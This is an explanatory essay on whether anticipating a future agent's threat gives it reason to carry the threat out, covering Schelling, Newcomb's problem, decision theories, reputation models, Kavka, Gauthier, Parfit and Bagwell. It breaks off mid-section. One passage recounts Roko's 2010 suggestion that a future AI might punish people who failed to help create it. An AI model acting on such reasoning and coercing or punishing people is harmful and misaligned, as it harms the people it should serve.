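# Does anticipating a future agent's threat give it a reason to carry the threat out?

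## What does it mean to anticipate a threat?

A threat is a plan to harm someone unless they do what one wants, when carrying it out would also leave one worse off. Once the other side has refused, carrying out the threat can't undo the refusal, and economists and philosophers have puzzled since at least 1960 over why anyone would do it. A stranger version of the puzzle has circulated since 2010, mostly among people interested in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between acts. In this version, the threatened party acts first, based on a prediction of what a later agent, who may not exist yet, will decide. The two exchange no messages. Could the earlier prediction give the later agent a reason to do the harm?

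The threatener is the agent that would impose a harm if its demand were not met, even though doing so would make it worse off. The target is the agent that faces the demand. The threatener carries out the threat if it imposes the harm after the target has refused.

### Threats, promises and trades

In his classic treatment, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling defined a threat as a declaration that one will do something if the other party misbehaves, even though one would by then plainly prefer not to do it. If a householder tells a trespasser that she will call the police, and would be glad to call them, she is giving what Schelling called a warning. If she says she will shoot him, and would much rather not, she is making a threat. Warnings are easy to explain because the speaker only has to follow her own interest, whereas threats need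 something more to back them up.

A threat does not have to harm the target more than the threatener, though some game theorists of Schelling's day thought it did. Schelling's counterexample is a man at breakfast who threatens to blow his brains out over your new suit unless you give him the last slice of toast. He has far more to lose than you do, but you will still hand over the toast if, and only if, you believe he has arranged things so that he must carry out the threat.

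The threatener would have to back his words with a commitment, meaning anything that fixes a later choice in advance so that the agent will not or cannot reconsider it. A driver going too fast to stop has made one. A threat is a conditional commitment because it fixes how the threatener will respond to either choice the target might make.

A promise is conditional in the same way, but it offers something the other party wants. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* points out that someone whose promise succeeds has to keep it, whereas someone whose threat succeeds doesn't have to carry it out. A threat that works therefore requires little of the threatener, who faces the burden of carrying it out only if it fails.

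Threats are hard to tell from ordinary trade because both have the form "I will do this if and only if you do that." The entry on coercion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "your money or your life", which could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. The usual way to tell them apart is to compare the proposal with a baseline, meaning how the person would have fared without it. The robber's proposal leaves his victim worse off than the baseline, while the drug company's does not. Philosophers disagree about how to pick the baseline in hard cases, but here it is enough to use the target's situation if the threatener had demanded nothing and done nothing.

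### An example with numbers

Suppose the threatener wants something worth 100 to it, and the target would lose 100 by providing it. If the target refuses, the threatener can impose a harm that makes the target lose 500 and the threatener lose 10. The baseline is zero for both.

| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Target complies | +100 | −100 |
| Target refuses, threatener carries out the threat | −10 | −500 |
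| Target refuses, threatener does nothing | 0 | 0 |

The threatener would pay at most 100 for what it wants and the target would accept no less than 100, so no trade would make both of them better off. The threatener can gain from this target only by making refusal look worse than compliance.

Now suppose the target has refused. The threatener is choosing between the last two rows of the table. It loses 10 by carrying out the threat and nothing by walking away. It gains nothing from the target's loss of 500, because it doesn't value harming the target, and it can no longer get the 100 it wanted. Schelling described a failed threat similarly: its purpose has disappeared, it no longer deters anything, and the commitment is the only remaining motive for the harm.

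The example assumes that nobody else is watching and that the two will never deal with each other again. Otherwise a reputation for vengeance might be worth more than 10. It also assumes that the threatener spares a target who complies, since a target who expected the harm either way would only add 100 to her losses by paying. This second assumption is reasonable, because the threatener would lose 10 and gain nothing by harming a compliant target. The only problem is that the threatener would also rather keep its 10 after a refusal, and a target who can read the table knows this.

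### Two orders of events

In the usual story, the threatener commits first, and the target sees the commitment before choosing. Schelling borrowed a phrase from accident law to describe how this leaves the other party with the "last clear chance" to avoid the damage. If the target sees that the harm will certainly follow a refusal, she must choose between losing 100 and losing 500. She pays, and the threatener collects its 100 without spending the 10 it would take to carry out the threat.

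In the other order, the target acts first. She predicts what the threatener will do if she refuses, and complies or refuses based on that prediction. The threatener later finds out what she did, and only then decides whether to impose the harm. It may not have existed when she acted, so it may have had no chance to commit to anything beforehand. An acausal threat is a threat meant to work through the target's prediction alone, with no message or other causal influence from the threatener to the target.

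Schelling wrote that a target's best defence is to do what the threat would forbid before anyone makes it, since the other side then has neither an incentive nor a commitment to retaliate. He also thought that a threat has to reach its target to have any effect. A kidnapper who can't get in touch with the victim's family can't collect a ransom. The philosopher Robert Nozick included the same requirement in his 1969 analysis of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes him as holding that one person coerces another only if, among other things, he communicates a claim to her about what he will do and she finds it credible. Under that condition, someone who gives in to an acausal threat has not been coerced, however frightened she was.

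But a definition can't settle whether the threat would work. Anyone who thinks it could must hold that an accurate enough prediction can take the place of the missing message. That idea comes from Newcomb's problem, which Nozick also introduced to philosophy in 1969.

### Newcomb's problem and four ways of choosing

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a standard version of Newcomb's problem. An agent may take both of two boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor, who has been right 99% of the time, put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. She has already made her prediction and left. If her record holds, agents who take only box B receive $990,000 on average, and agents who take both receive $11,000. Yet the contents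 of box B are already fixed, and whatever they are, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only box B.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The contents of box B are already fixed when the agent chooses, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes. Defenders of CDT accept that people who do this usually leave with $1,000, but reply that the predictor is rewarding irrationality.

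An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about how things are. Learning that it had left the $1,000 behind would be excellent news, because that would mean box B is almost certainly full. The agent therefore takes only box B.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory (FDT), which succeeds Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory (TDT). An agent who follows FDT chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The predictor modelled the agent's procedure, so when the agent imagines taking one box, she also imagines the predictor having foreseen it, and she takes one box. FDT differs from EDT in another stock case, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. A standard follower of EDT gives up smoking, because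 smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A follower of FDT smokes, because the lesion is not a prediction of her choice and whether she has it does not depend on what she decides.

An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before it made an observation, and keeps to it afterwards. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation it might meet. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B only for people who would leave the $1,000 even after seeing the million. An agent who sees two full boxes gains $1,000 by taking both, and followers of both CDT and EDT will do so. An updateless agent leaves the $1,000, because the policy of leaving it was the most likely to get box B filled. (FDT gives the same answer, and its preferred form ranks whole policies.) The updateless agent is uncomfortably like a threatener whose target has just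 refused. Each can see that the other party has already moved, and keeping to the policy now means a certain loss, of $1,000 in the first case and 10 in the second.

### The post of July 2010

The question became widely known through a July 2010 post by a user called Roko on LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky had founded. Roko suggested that a future artificial intelligence might punish people who had foreseen it and not done all they could to help bring it about. Yudkowsky replied angrily, deleted the post and its comments, and banned the topic from the site for several years. He later explained that he had never thought Roko's scenario was right, but had worried that some variant of it might be and saw no benefit in spreading such ideas. The ban instead drew more attention to the idea. Other websites took up the story under the name "Roko's basilisk", after the legendary reptile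 that kills with a glance, and many of them assumed that LessWrong's users believed the argument. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* later disputed much of this coverage, pointing out that most commenters had rejected the argument.

### Expecting a threat and tracking the threatener

A target who moves first can rely only on a forecast, her estimate of how likely the threatener is to carry out the threat. In the running example, she loses 100 by complying and risks losing 500 by refusing. If she cares only about her own expected loss in this one encounter, she complies whenever her forecast is above one in five.

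But two people can hold the same forecast for different reasons. Imagine two targets who are each 90% sure that the threatener would carry out its threat. The first has studied the threatener's decision procedure and allows a 10% chance that she has misread it. The second has never looked at it. She assumes that powerful agents are vindictive, and would have given the same 90% for any of them. Each expects to lose 450 by refusing, so each complies.

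Now suppose the threatener adopts a policy of not carrying out the threat when a target refuses, and nothing else changes. The first target reads the new procedure and lowers her forecast to 10%. Refusing now has an expected cost of only 50, so she refuses. The second target's forecast stays at 90%, so she still pays.

A forecast tracks a policy if the forecast would have been different had the policy been different. Only the first target's forecast tracks the threatener's policy. A forecast can also be accurate without tracking. If the second target happens to face a vindictive threatener, her forecast is right, but only by luck, because she would have made the same forecast if the threatener weren't vindictive.

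Yudkowsky and Soares use pocket calculators to illustrate the underlying distinction. A scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, so a different display would have caused her to write something different. A target who watches a threatener commit itself is in the scribe's position. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will also give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other, because both compute the same sum. If one is a little unreliable, the link between their answers is weaker but still exists. A forecast made before the threatener exists could track its policy only in this second way. The target would have to work through the same procedure that the threatener will later run, or one close enough to it. Finally, the scribe's calculator and another may both happen to be pink, but their colors are independent, since the other would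 still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

A policy of carrying out threats earns the threatener 100 from the first target, who would not have paid a threatener without that policy. It earns nothing extra from the second target, because she would have paid either way, and if she had refused, the policy would have cost the threatener 10.

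## Why would anyone carry out a threat that has already failed?

Game theorists solve the running example by starting at its end. After a refusal, the threatener does better to keep its 10, so it walks away. The target can work this out before she chooses, so she refuses, and the threatener gains nothing from the threat. In this method, called backward induction, you find the best choice at the last decision, take its result as given, and move back one decision at a time to the start.

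The target has no good reason to fear the threat, because the threatener would drop its plan to punish her if she refused to pay. She might still pay out of fear, since paying is her best choice if she expects the threatener to carry out the threat. The threatener then loses nothing by having planned the punishment, because it never has to do anything it would regret. Paying and planning to punish a refusal therefore form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing strategy while the other's stays the same.

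In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard that excludes such equilibria. A subgame is what remains of a game from some decision onward, provided that whoever makes the decision knows everything that has happened so far. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. A refusal begins a subgame in which the only decision is whether to carry out the threat, and doing so would leave the threatener worse off. Game theorists call a threat that fails this test empty.

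The example has no audience or later encounter, and the argument assumes that the threatener can still choose whether to carry out the threat after the target refuses. Most explanations of why people carry out failed threats drop one of these assumptions.

### The chain-store game

One possible reason to punish a target who ignored a threat is to make the next target take the threat seriously. *The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) tests this idea with an imaginary chain store that has branches in 20 towns and one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide one after another whether to open a shop, and each sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor enters, the chain store can either share the market or start a ruinous price war.

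| What happens in one town | Competitor | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Competitor enters, store shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, store starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

A price war is a threat in the sense used here, since the store earns 2 less by fighting an entrant than by sharing the market with it. If the store shares the market in all 20 towns, it earns 40. If it fights the first three entrants and deters the other 17, it earns 85. Most people would expect the store to fight.

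Backward induction rules this out. In the twentieth town the store has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market, and the last competitor enters because she knows it will. What happens in the nineteenth town therefore can't affect the twentieth. A price war there would cost the store 2 and gain it nothing, so it shares again. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town and every earlier one. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, all 20 competitors enter and the store never fights.

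Selten did not think real people would behave like this. In his 1974 working paper of the same title, he described the conflict between plausible behaviour and game-theoretic reasoning as disturbing, and suggested that explaining human behaviour would require a theory of limited rationality. Other economists kept the assumption that the players are fully rational but questioned the assumption about what the competitors know. The induction works only if every competitor is certain what the store will do at every later stage. Rosenthal argued in 1981 that players should instead assign a probability to each later choice.

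### A small chance of a threatener who likes to punish

Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) made the competitors slightly unsure of what the incumbent firm wants, though the firm itself knows. The firm is probably an ordinary one that loses money by fighting, but there is a small chance that it is a "strong" firm, which prefers fighting to giving way.

A strong firm always fights, so an ordinary firm that gives way even once proves that it is ordinary. From then on, Selten's argument applies and everyone enters. An ordinary firm can avoid this by imitating a strong one. Early on, a single fight protects its profits in many later towns, so it is willing to fight. Competitors who foresee this stay out, so the firm may never have to fight.

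Kreps and Wilson's result uses *b*, the highest probability of a fight at which a competitor would still enter. If *n* competitors have yet to decide, including the present one, she stays out whenever the probability that the firm is strong exceeds *bⁿ*. This threshold falls quickly as *n* grows. When *b* is one half, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the firm is strong keeps competitors out as long as more than ten have yet to decide.

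In the running example, a target refuses unless her forecast is above one in five, so *b* is one fifth. Suppose the threatener will meet 20 such targets in turn, and they initially think there is a 1% chance that it is the strong kind. With three targets to go, the threshold is one fifth cubed, or 0.8%, which is below 1%. The first 18 targets therefore all pay, and the threatener collects 1,800.

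If the first target had refused, an ordinary threatener would have carried out the threat. Doing so costs 10, but sparing her would reveal what kind of threatener it was, and it would lose the 1,700 it could otherwise collect from the next 17 targets.

The arrangement starts to fail at the nineteenth target. With two targets left, the threshold is 4%, and she puts the chance that the threatener is strong at only 1%, so she refuses. An ordinary threatener then carries out the threat only about 4% of the time. If the nineteenth target is harmed, the last target raises her estimate that the threatener is strong from 1% to 20%, following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. She is then indifferent between paying and refusing, and in equilibrium she pays one time in ten. That gives the threatener an expected 10, which is what it spent on harming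 the nineteenth target. If the last target refuses, an ordinary threatener never carries out the threat.

Targets don't strictly need to doubt what the threatener wants. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that every target might know the threatener is ordinary, as long as this isn't common knowledge, which would also require everyone to know that everyone knows it, and so on. A target who thinks others may be in doubt has reason to expect the threatener to punish it to influence those others. Milgrom and Roberts worked out precise versions of this argument in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982).

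Targets can have reputations to protect too. In a second model, Kreps and Wilson let the same firm repeatedly face a single competitor, who might be the kind that enters even when she is sure of a fight. In each round, an ordinary player on either side gives in with a small probability and otherwise holds out for another round. The two can therefore fight for a long time, although each would rather the fighting stopped.

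A reputation is useful only in later encounters, so in a single, final encounter the threatener gets nothing in return for the 10 it loses by carrying out the threat. The target might still pay if she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the threatener is the strong kind. But her fear would not give an ordinary threatener a reason to punish her if she refused, and a strong one would punish her only because it wanted to all along.

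### Schelling's devices

Schelling's solution was to change the situation before the target chooses. In the running example, the threatener can arrange to lose more than 10 if it backs down, or make backing down impossible.

Suppose the threatener deposits 15 with a third party, who will keep the money if the threatener spares a target who has refused. After a refusal, the threatener now loses 10 by carrying out the threat and 15 by walking away. By backward induction, the target foresees that refusing would bring the harm, so she pays, and the threatener gets its deposit back. The previously empty threat is now part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Burning a bridge behind one's own army has the same effect, except that it removes the option of retreat instead of penalizing it.

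A threatener can also hand the decision to somebody else. Schelling mentioned extortionists who employ thugs and sadists to collect their money. An extortionist might be reluctant to use pointless violence once a victim has refused, but a sadist won't be. These enforcers resemble the strong firm in Kreps and Wilson's model because they prefer to carry out the threat, except that here the threatener has deliberately hired someone with that preference.

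A machine can serve the same purpose by imposing the harm automatically after a refusal, so nobody can reconsider. But the threatener will lose its 10 whenever the machine goes off, even if the target refused because she misunderstood the demand or had no means of paying. A threatener who could still choose would call off the harm in such a case, but having that choice is what made the threat empty.

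Finally, a threatener can stake its reputation on carrying out the threat. A union leader who publicly says he will call a strike, and then doesn't, will find it harder to bargain next year. In the 20-target example, the threatener's reputation was at stake automatically because every later target was watching. Schelling's negotiator deliberately makes his threat in front of an audience, so that backing down in this dispute will weaken his position in others.

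These devices must be in place before the target chooses, and she has to know about them, or at least suspect them. If one is in place and she refuses anyway, the harm follows because either backing down is now worse for the threatener than carrying out the threat, or the threatener can no longer stop it.

### Anger

People often carry out threats because they are angry, without having arranged in advance to do so. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1987 that emotions can make threats and promises credible when self-interest alone would not, and Robert Frank developed a similar idea in *Passions Within Reason* the following year.

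Frank's example is a man with a $200 briefcase that a colleague would like to steal. Taking the thief to court would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings, so a thief who thinks him purely self-interested can take the briefcase safely. If the owner is known for flying into a rage over theft, the thief expects to end up in court and leaves it alone. The owner is better off with a temper, provided others can tell he has one. Frank thought they often could, because people find it hard to fake or hide strong feelings.

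Suppose a refusal makes the threatener so angry that hurting the target is worth 15 to it. It would lose 10 by carrying out the threat, for a net gain of 5. A target who knows this will give in. Schelling would call this a warning rather than a threat, because the threatener has an incentive to carry it out after a refusal.

The anger has to depend on what the target does. Hirshleifer distinguished feelings that respond to someone's behaviour, such as anger and gratitude, from standing goodwill or ill will. A threatener with standing ill will, whose enjoyment of hurting the target outweighed the 10 it costs, would hurt her whether she paid or not, so she would have no reason to pay.

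Anger explains why an angry threatener would carry out a failed threat, but the threatener in the original example gets nothing out of the target's suffering. That threatener would have to become a different sort of agent before anger could motivate it.

### An intention with nothing behind it

Philosophers have concentrated on a threatener that has no device or temper to make it follow through, and simply decides to do so. They suppose that the target is good at spotting bluffs, so the threatener can frighten her only by sincerely intending to carry out the threat. They then ask whether, if it was rational to form that intention, it is rational to act on it once the threat has failed.

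Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nation that can probably prevent a nuclear attack, but only if it really intends to retaliate, because a bluff would be discovered. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might endanger everyone else, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka concluded that the nation would be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on.

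We normally intend to do something because we want to do it or want what it will bring about. But the reasons for having a deterrent intention have nothing to do with wanting to carry it out. Kavka pointed out that forming an intention is itself an act, and that the intention is also the beginning of the act intended. We can judge an intention in either way, and the two judgments usually agree, but in cases of deterrence they differ.

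Kavka also argued that a rational and morally good person couldn't form an intention to retaliate by willpower alone, because they would know that when the time came they would have conclusive reasons not to. But they could start a process, such as a program of re-education, that would make them willing to retaliate. Schelling had discussed handing the decision to vengeful people or to machines, and Kavka added the option of handing it to one's own future self. He called this self-corruption, and thought it could be right in a terrible enough situation.

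Kavka was writing about morality, but the running example raises the same problem for plain self-interest. Sincerely intending to carry out the threat could gain the threatener 100, but acting on that intention would lose it 10 and gain it nothing. A threatener that understands this will have trouble forming the intention.

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) removed the other party's response from the problem. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. The money will be in your account hours before you would drink, and you are free to change your mind. Almost anyone would put up with a day's illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, so drinking will only make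 you ill. Kavka thought that a rational person who foresaw this could not form the intention, and so could not collect the money.

### Gauthier's defence of carrying out

David Gauthier disagreed, arguing in his 1984 article *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* that if it is rational to adopt a threat, it is rational to carry it out. Suppose the threatener believes that a sincere threat has probability *q* of making the target pay. The threat is then worth 100*q* − 10(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive when *q* is above one in eleven, so it can be worth making even if it is very likely to fail. If the target then refuses, the threatener is in a situation it foresaw and accepted. Gauthier held that if it still agrees with its original reasoning, it should carry out the threat and lose the 10.

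Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, argued similarly about permissibility that if making a threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification. Brams and Kilgour objected that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if a prior commitment guarantees that the threatener will follow through. That would require Schelling's devices, and Gauthier wanted to show that a rational agent could do without them.

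In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), David Lewis agreed that forming the intention to carry out a threat could be right, but insisted that acting on it could still be wrong. Gauthier had called this inconsistent. Lewis replied that he was judging two different acts, performed at different times. In the running example, he would say that a threatener who thinks the odds of success are better than one in eleven is right to form the intention if it can, but wrong to spend the 10 afterwards, even though forming the intention may cause it to do so.

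Lewis noted a possible argument for Gauthier's side. To give yourself an intention, you need to give yourself some desire that will move you to act on it. Once you have that desire, carrying out the threat satisfies it, and so looks rational. Lewis thought it was rational only in a minimal sense, because the act serves the desire you implanted but not your desires taken as a whole.

Lewis also saw no need for a single verdict on a person who forms such an intention. Officers who stand ready to launch a useless retaliation may be protecting their country in the best way available, but they are also prepared to commit a massacre. He added that the paradox was good fun for philosophers but had nothing to do with the deterrence his own country practised.

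### Gauthier changes his mind

Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier had changed his mind about simple threats. He compares them with assurances, his word for sincere undertakings to do something in return for help.

My crops will be ripe next week and yours the week after. If I can convince you that I will help with your harvest, you will help with mine, and we will both be better off than if we each work alone. But once you have helped me, I have nothing to gain by helping you, because I am about to sell the farm and move away. Gauthier thinks I should help you anyway, because keeping my word leaves me better off than if I had never given it. Without my assurance, I would have had to harvest alone.

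Gauthier thinks the person in the toxin puzzle should drink the toxin for the same reason. If she drinks it, she ends up with a day's illness and a million dollars, and she would have had neither if she had never formed the intention. He asks us to imagine that she could convince the billionaire only by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into her mouth in the morning. She would surely accept this for a million dollars. Just deciding to drink would get her the same money without the miserable night, so he finds it odd to call that decision irrational.

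Carrying out a failed threat does badly on this test, because it leaves the threatener with −10, when it would have had 0 if it had never made the threat. Unlike an assurance, a threat has to be carried out only when it has brought no benefit. Gauthier concluded that a rational agent would not carry out an isolated threat, and that an agent who knew this about itself could not sincerely make one.

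Gauthier's test also separates the failed threatener from the agent in the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Even after leaving the $1,000 behind, that agent is far richer than she would have been without her policy. The threatener has only the policy. (Followers of FDT don't use this test, and their verdict on the threatener depends on what the target was responding to when she made her forecast.)

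Gauthier now thought that his mistake in 1984 was to ignore what the threatener learns from the refusal. When it made the threat, it believed that threatening was its best option, but it now knows that the threat has made it worse off. If it carries out the threat anyway, it disregards this knowledge.

But the new test has a drawback, which Gauthier illustrates with another pair of farmers. Suppose that exchanging help with you will probably be good for me, but there is a one-in-five chance that it will turn out badly. On average I do better with the exchange, so I would like to promise to help you whatever happens. Under the new test, I would break my word in the bad case, because I would then have been better off never giving it. You can foresee this, and if a four-in-five chance of my help isn't enough for you, we both lose an exchange that each of us could expect to benefit from. The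 1984 view would have allowed that exchange.

Gauthier tried to recover some of this by allowing agents to adopt policies. Suppose a threatener has a policy of making threats and carrying them out. One target has already paid it 100, and now another refuses. Carrying out the threat would lose it 10, leaving it with 90. Without the policy it would have had nothing, so carrying out the threat is rational by Gauthier's revised standard. It could carry out nine such threats and still be ahead. A threatener whose only target refuses has no earlier gains to offset the loss of 10 and can't expect any later.

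Gauthier also ruled out what he called apocalyptic threats, where carrying out a failed threat would lose the threatener more than its whole policy could ever gain. If carrying out the threat in the example lost the threatener 10,000 instead of 10, a few successes at 100 each would not make up for it. He thought no rational agent could sincerely make such a threat, even if it was almost certain to work. He suspected that threats might not be rational at all among fully rational people, because the right response to a threatener might be a policy of resisting.

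The revised view and the reputation models differ on the last encounter. In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary threatener always spares the last target, however much the earlier ones have paid. Gauthier's threatener punishes the last target if its past gains are large enough. It is strange that past gains should have this effect, since the threatener keeps them whatever it does.

### Parfit's reply

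Parfit (2001) argues against this point in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* with a story about resisting threats. You and I are on a desert island and can read each other's intentions. You keep threatening to blow us both up unless I serve you, so I train myself to ignore threats, and you mostly leave me alone. Then, in a careless moment, you threaten to blow us up unless I give you a coconut. If I ignore this threat, as I have trained myself to do, we will both die.

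Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational for me to refuse to hand over the coconut, because he thought that if I had good reason to acquire a disposition, I should act on it. He later added that I must still have reason to believe that acquiring it made my life go better, which lets me hand over the coconut. But Parfit changes the story so that I would have died long ago without my disposition. It has then made my life go better on balance, so on Gauthier's revised view I should again refuse, and die. Parfit thinks this makes no sense, because the fact that the disposition once saved me gives me no reason to act on it now, when doing so will kill me.

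The same objection applies to the threatener who has collected 100 and is about to spend 10 carrying out its threat against its last target. Parfit suggests that Gauthier could avoid the problem by asking whether the disposition is in one's interest at the time of acting. A threatener with no later targets would then spare the last one. But Gauthier's view would also no longer support keeping a costly promise after the other side has done its part, which is what he most wanted to defend.

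Parfit thinks it can be rational to make yourself irrational, but that what you then do is still irrational. In an example he takes from Schelling, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. The robber has watched him take it and now has no reason to stay, so taking the drug was rational. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit finds it hard to believe that burning them is rational, as Gauthier's view implies, just because it results from a disposition that was good to have.

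The threatener would benefit from a drug of this kind, one that made it certain to punish a refusal. If the target saw it take the drug, she would pay. Parfit would call it rational to take the drug but irrational to spend the 10 on punishing her if she refused, even though the threatener might by then be unable to stop itself.

Gauthier answered that a threatener that thinks it irrational to carry out a threat may be unable to form the intention to do so, so it will do better if it accepts his theory. Parfit replies that people can acquire dispositions they think irrational, as the man with the drug did. He also doubts that anyone could come to believe a theory merely because believing it would be useful, and even if they could, that wouldn't make the theory true. He adds an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Gauthier originally used the ordinary theory of self-interest to argue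 that we should adopt his theory in its place. But the two theories conflict, so if the ordinary theory is true, his is false, and if the ordinary theory is false, it doesn't matter what it recommends.

Parfit seems to have the stronger argument, because the usefulness of being disposed to punish doesn't make the punishment itself useful. But he and Gauthier agree that a threatener can gain by acquiring the disposition before the target chooses. They disagree about whether carrying out the threat is rational, which doesn't matter to the target. She only needs to know whether the harm will follow if she refuses.

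A threatener that comes into existence only after the refusal is in a different position. It could not have formed an intention, adopted a policy or swallowed a drug in time to influence her. If it acquired the disposition to punish now, it would lose 10 by acting on it and would have gained nothing by having it. Anyone who claims that it has a reason to punish her would have to show that its choice is somehow connected to her earlier forecast.

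## Does a threat work if the target cannot see the commitment behind it?

Schelling thought a commitment was useless unless the other side reliably learned of it, which is why his kidnapper needs a way to contact the family. Suppose the threatener has rigged a machine to harm the target if she refuses, but she is at sea without a radio. She will act as she would have without the machine. The threatener gains nothing by building it and loses 10 if it goes off.

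Most targets have imperfect information about a commitment, such as rumours or reports that are usually right. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight unreliability in the target's information removes the whole advantage of moving first.

### Bagwell's example

Bagwell's argument covers games in which a leader moves and a follower then responds. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through Bagwell's example by computer, using the payoffs below. The paper labels the moves only with letters, but we can think of the players as two firms in one market. The leader can press for a larger share or hold back, and the follower can give way or stand firm. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

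| | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader presses | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader holds back | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If neither firm can see what the other does, the leader holds back, because pressing would lower its payoff by 1 whatever the follower did. The follower expects this and stands firm, and each gets 4. If the follower can see the leader's move perfectly, the leader presses. The follower then gets 2 by giving way and 1 by standing firm, so it gives way, and the leader gets 5. Pressing is like setting up a commitment to punish, because both are worth doing only for their effect on how the other side responds.

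Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's move that is wrong 1% of the time. Bagwell focused on pure strategies, in which a player never leaves a choice to chance. Is there a pure-strategy equilibrium in which the leader presses?

If the leader always pressed in equilibrium, the follower would correctly expect it and be certain of it before opening the report. She would take any report that the leader had held back to be one of the 1% that are wrong, so she would give way whatever the report indicated. But then the leader could collect 6 instead of 5 by holding back, so always pressing can't be part of an equilibrium.

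In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, the leader holds back and the follower stands firm regardless of the report. Each gets 4, the same as if the follower could see nothing. The same reasoning holds even if the report is wrong only one time in a million. It fails only when the report is never wrong, because then a follower who reads that the leader held back has to believe it.

### The same argument with a threat

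In the running example, suppose the threatener can secretly install a machine that will harm the target if she refuses, and that installing it lowers the threatener's payoff by 1. Without the machine, the threatener will spare her.

| | Target pays | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener installs the machine | 99, −100 | −11, −500 |
| Threatener does not install it | 100, −100 | 0, 0 |

If the target could see perfectly, the threatener would install the machine and collect 99. If the target's information is wrong 1% of the time, Bagwell's argument applies. A target who was certain that the machine existed would pay even if her informant reported that it didn't, so the threatener could save 1 by not installing it. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, the threatener doesn't install the machine and the target refuses to pay.

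The installation cost matters here, even though it is small. If the machine were free, a threatener facing a target who was certain to pay would have no reason not to install it. There would then be an equilibrium in which the threatener installs the machine and the target pays, even if the target could see nothing. But if there were even a slight chance that the target would refuse by mistake, the threatener would prefer not to install the machine, because having it would bring an expected loss.

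### Leaving the choice to chance

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies, in which a player chooses at random with fixed odds. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium in which the leader keeps almost all its advantage when the noise is small.

With a 1% error rate, the leader in Bagwell's example presses 99% of the time. The follower gives way whenever she gets a report that the leader pressed. A report that it held back is equally likely to be true or false, because the leader holds back as often as the report is wrong. After such a report, she does equally well whether or not she gives way, and she gives way about 49% of the time. At that rate, the leader also does equally well by pressing or holding back, so it is willing to choose at random. It gets 4.99 on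 average, just short of the 5 it would get if she could see its choice perfectly.

The threat has an equilibrium of this kind too. The threatener installs the machine 96% of the time and earns almost 99 on average. When the informant finds no machine, there is still a one-in-five chance that one is installed. The target is then indifferent between paying and refusing, and in equilibrium she pays 99% of the time.

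Turocy finds that the leader's advantage survives in this way as long as the report is right at least 75% of the time. Pressing loses the leader 1, and getting the follower to give way is worth 2, so pressing has to raise the chance that she gives way by at least 50 percentage points. If she simply believes a report that is right 75% of the time, pressing raises that chance from 25% to 75%, which is just enough. The threatener risks little to gain 100, so its advantage can survive as long as the target's information is right about 53% of the time.

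But Bagwell's original equilibrium still exists, as does a second mixed one in which the leader almost always holds back. Game theorists have disagreed about which to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens developed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the one favouring the leader. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that, except for special payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise can still be approximated in equilibrium when a little noise is added. By contrast, Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, compared ways players might learn or evolve. Only one always led to the outcome that favours the leader, and in typical cases the leader lost its advantage in the long run.

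### What people do

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the prediction on 120 economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin. The payoffs were in German marks and had the same structure as Bagwell's. Forty students played each of three versions, half as leaders and half as followers. Each student played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice.

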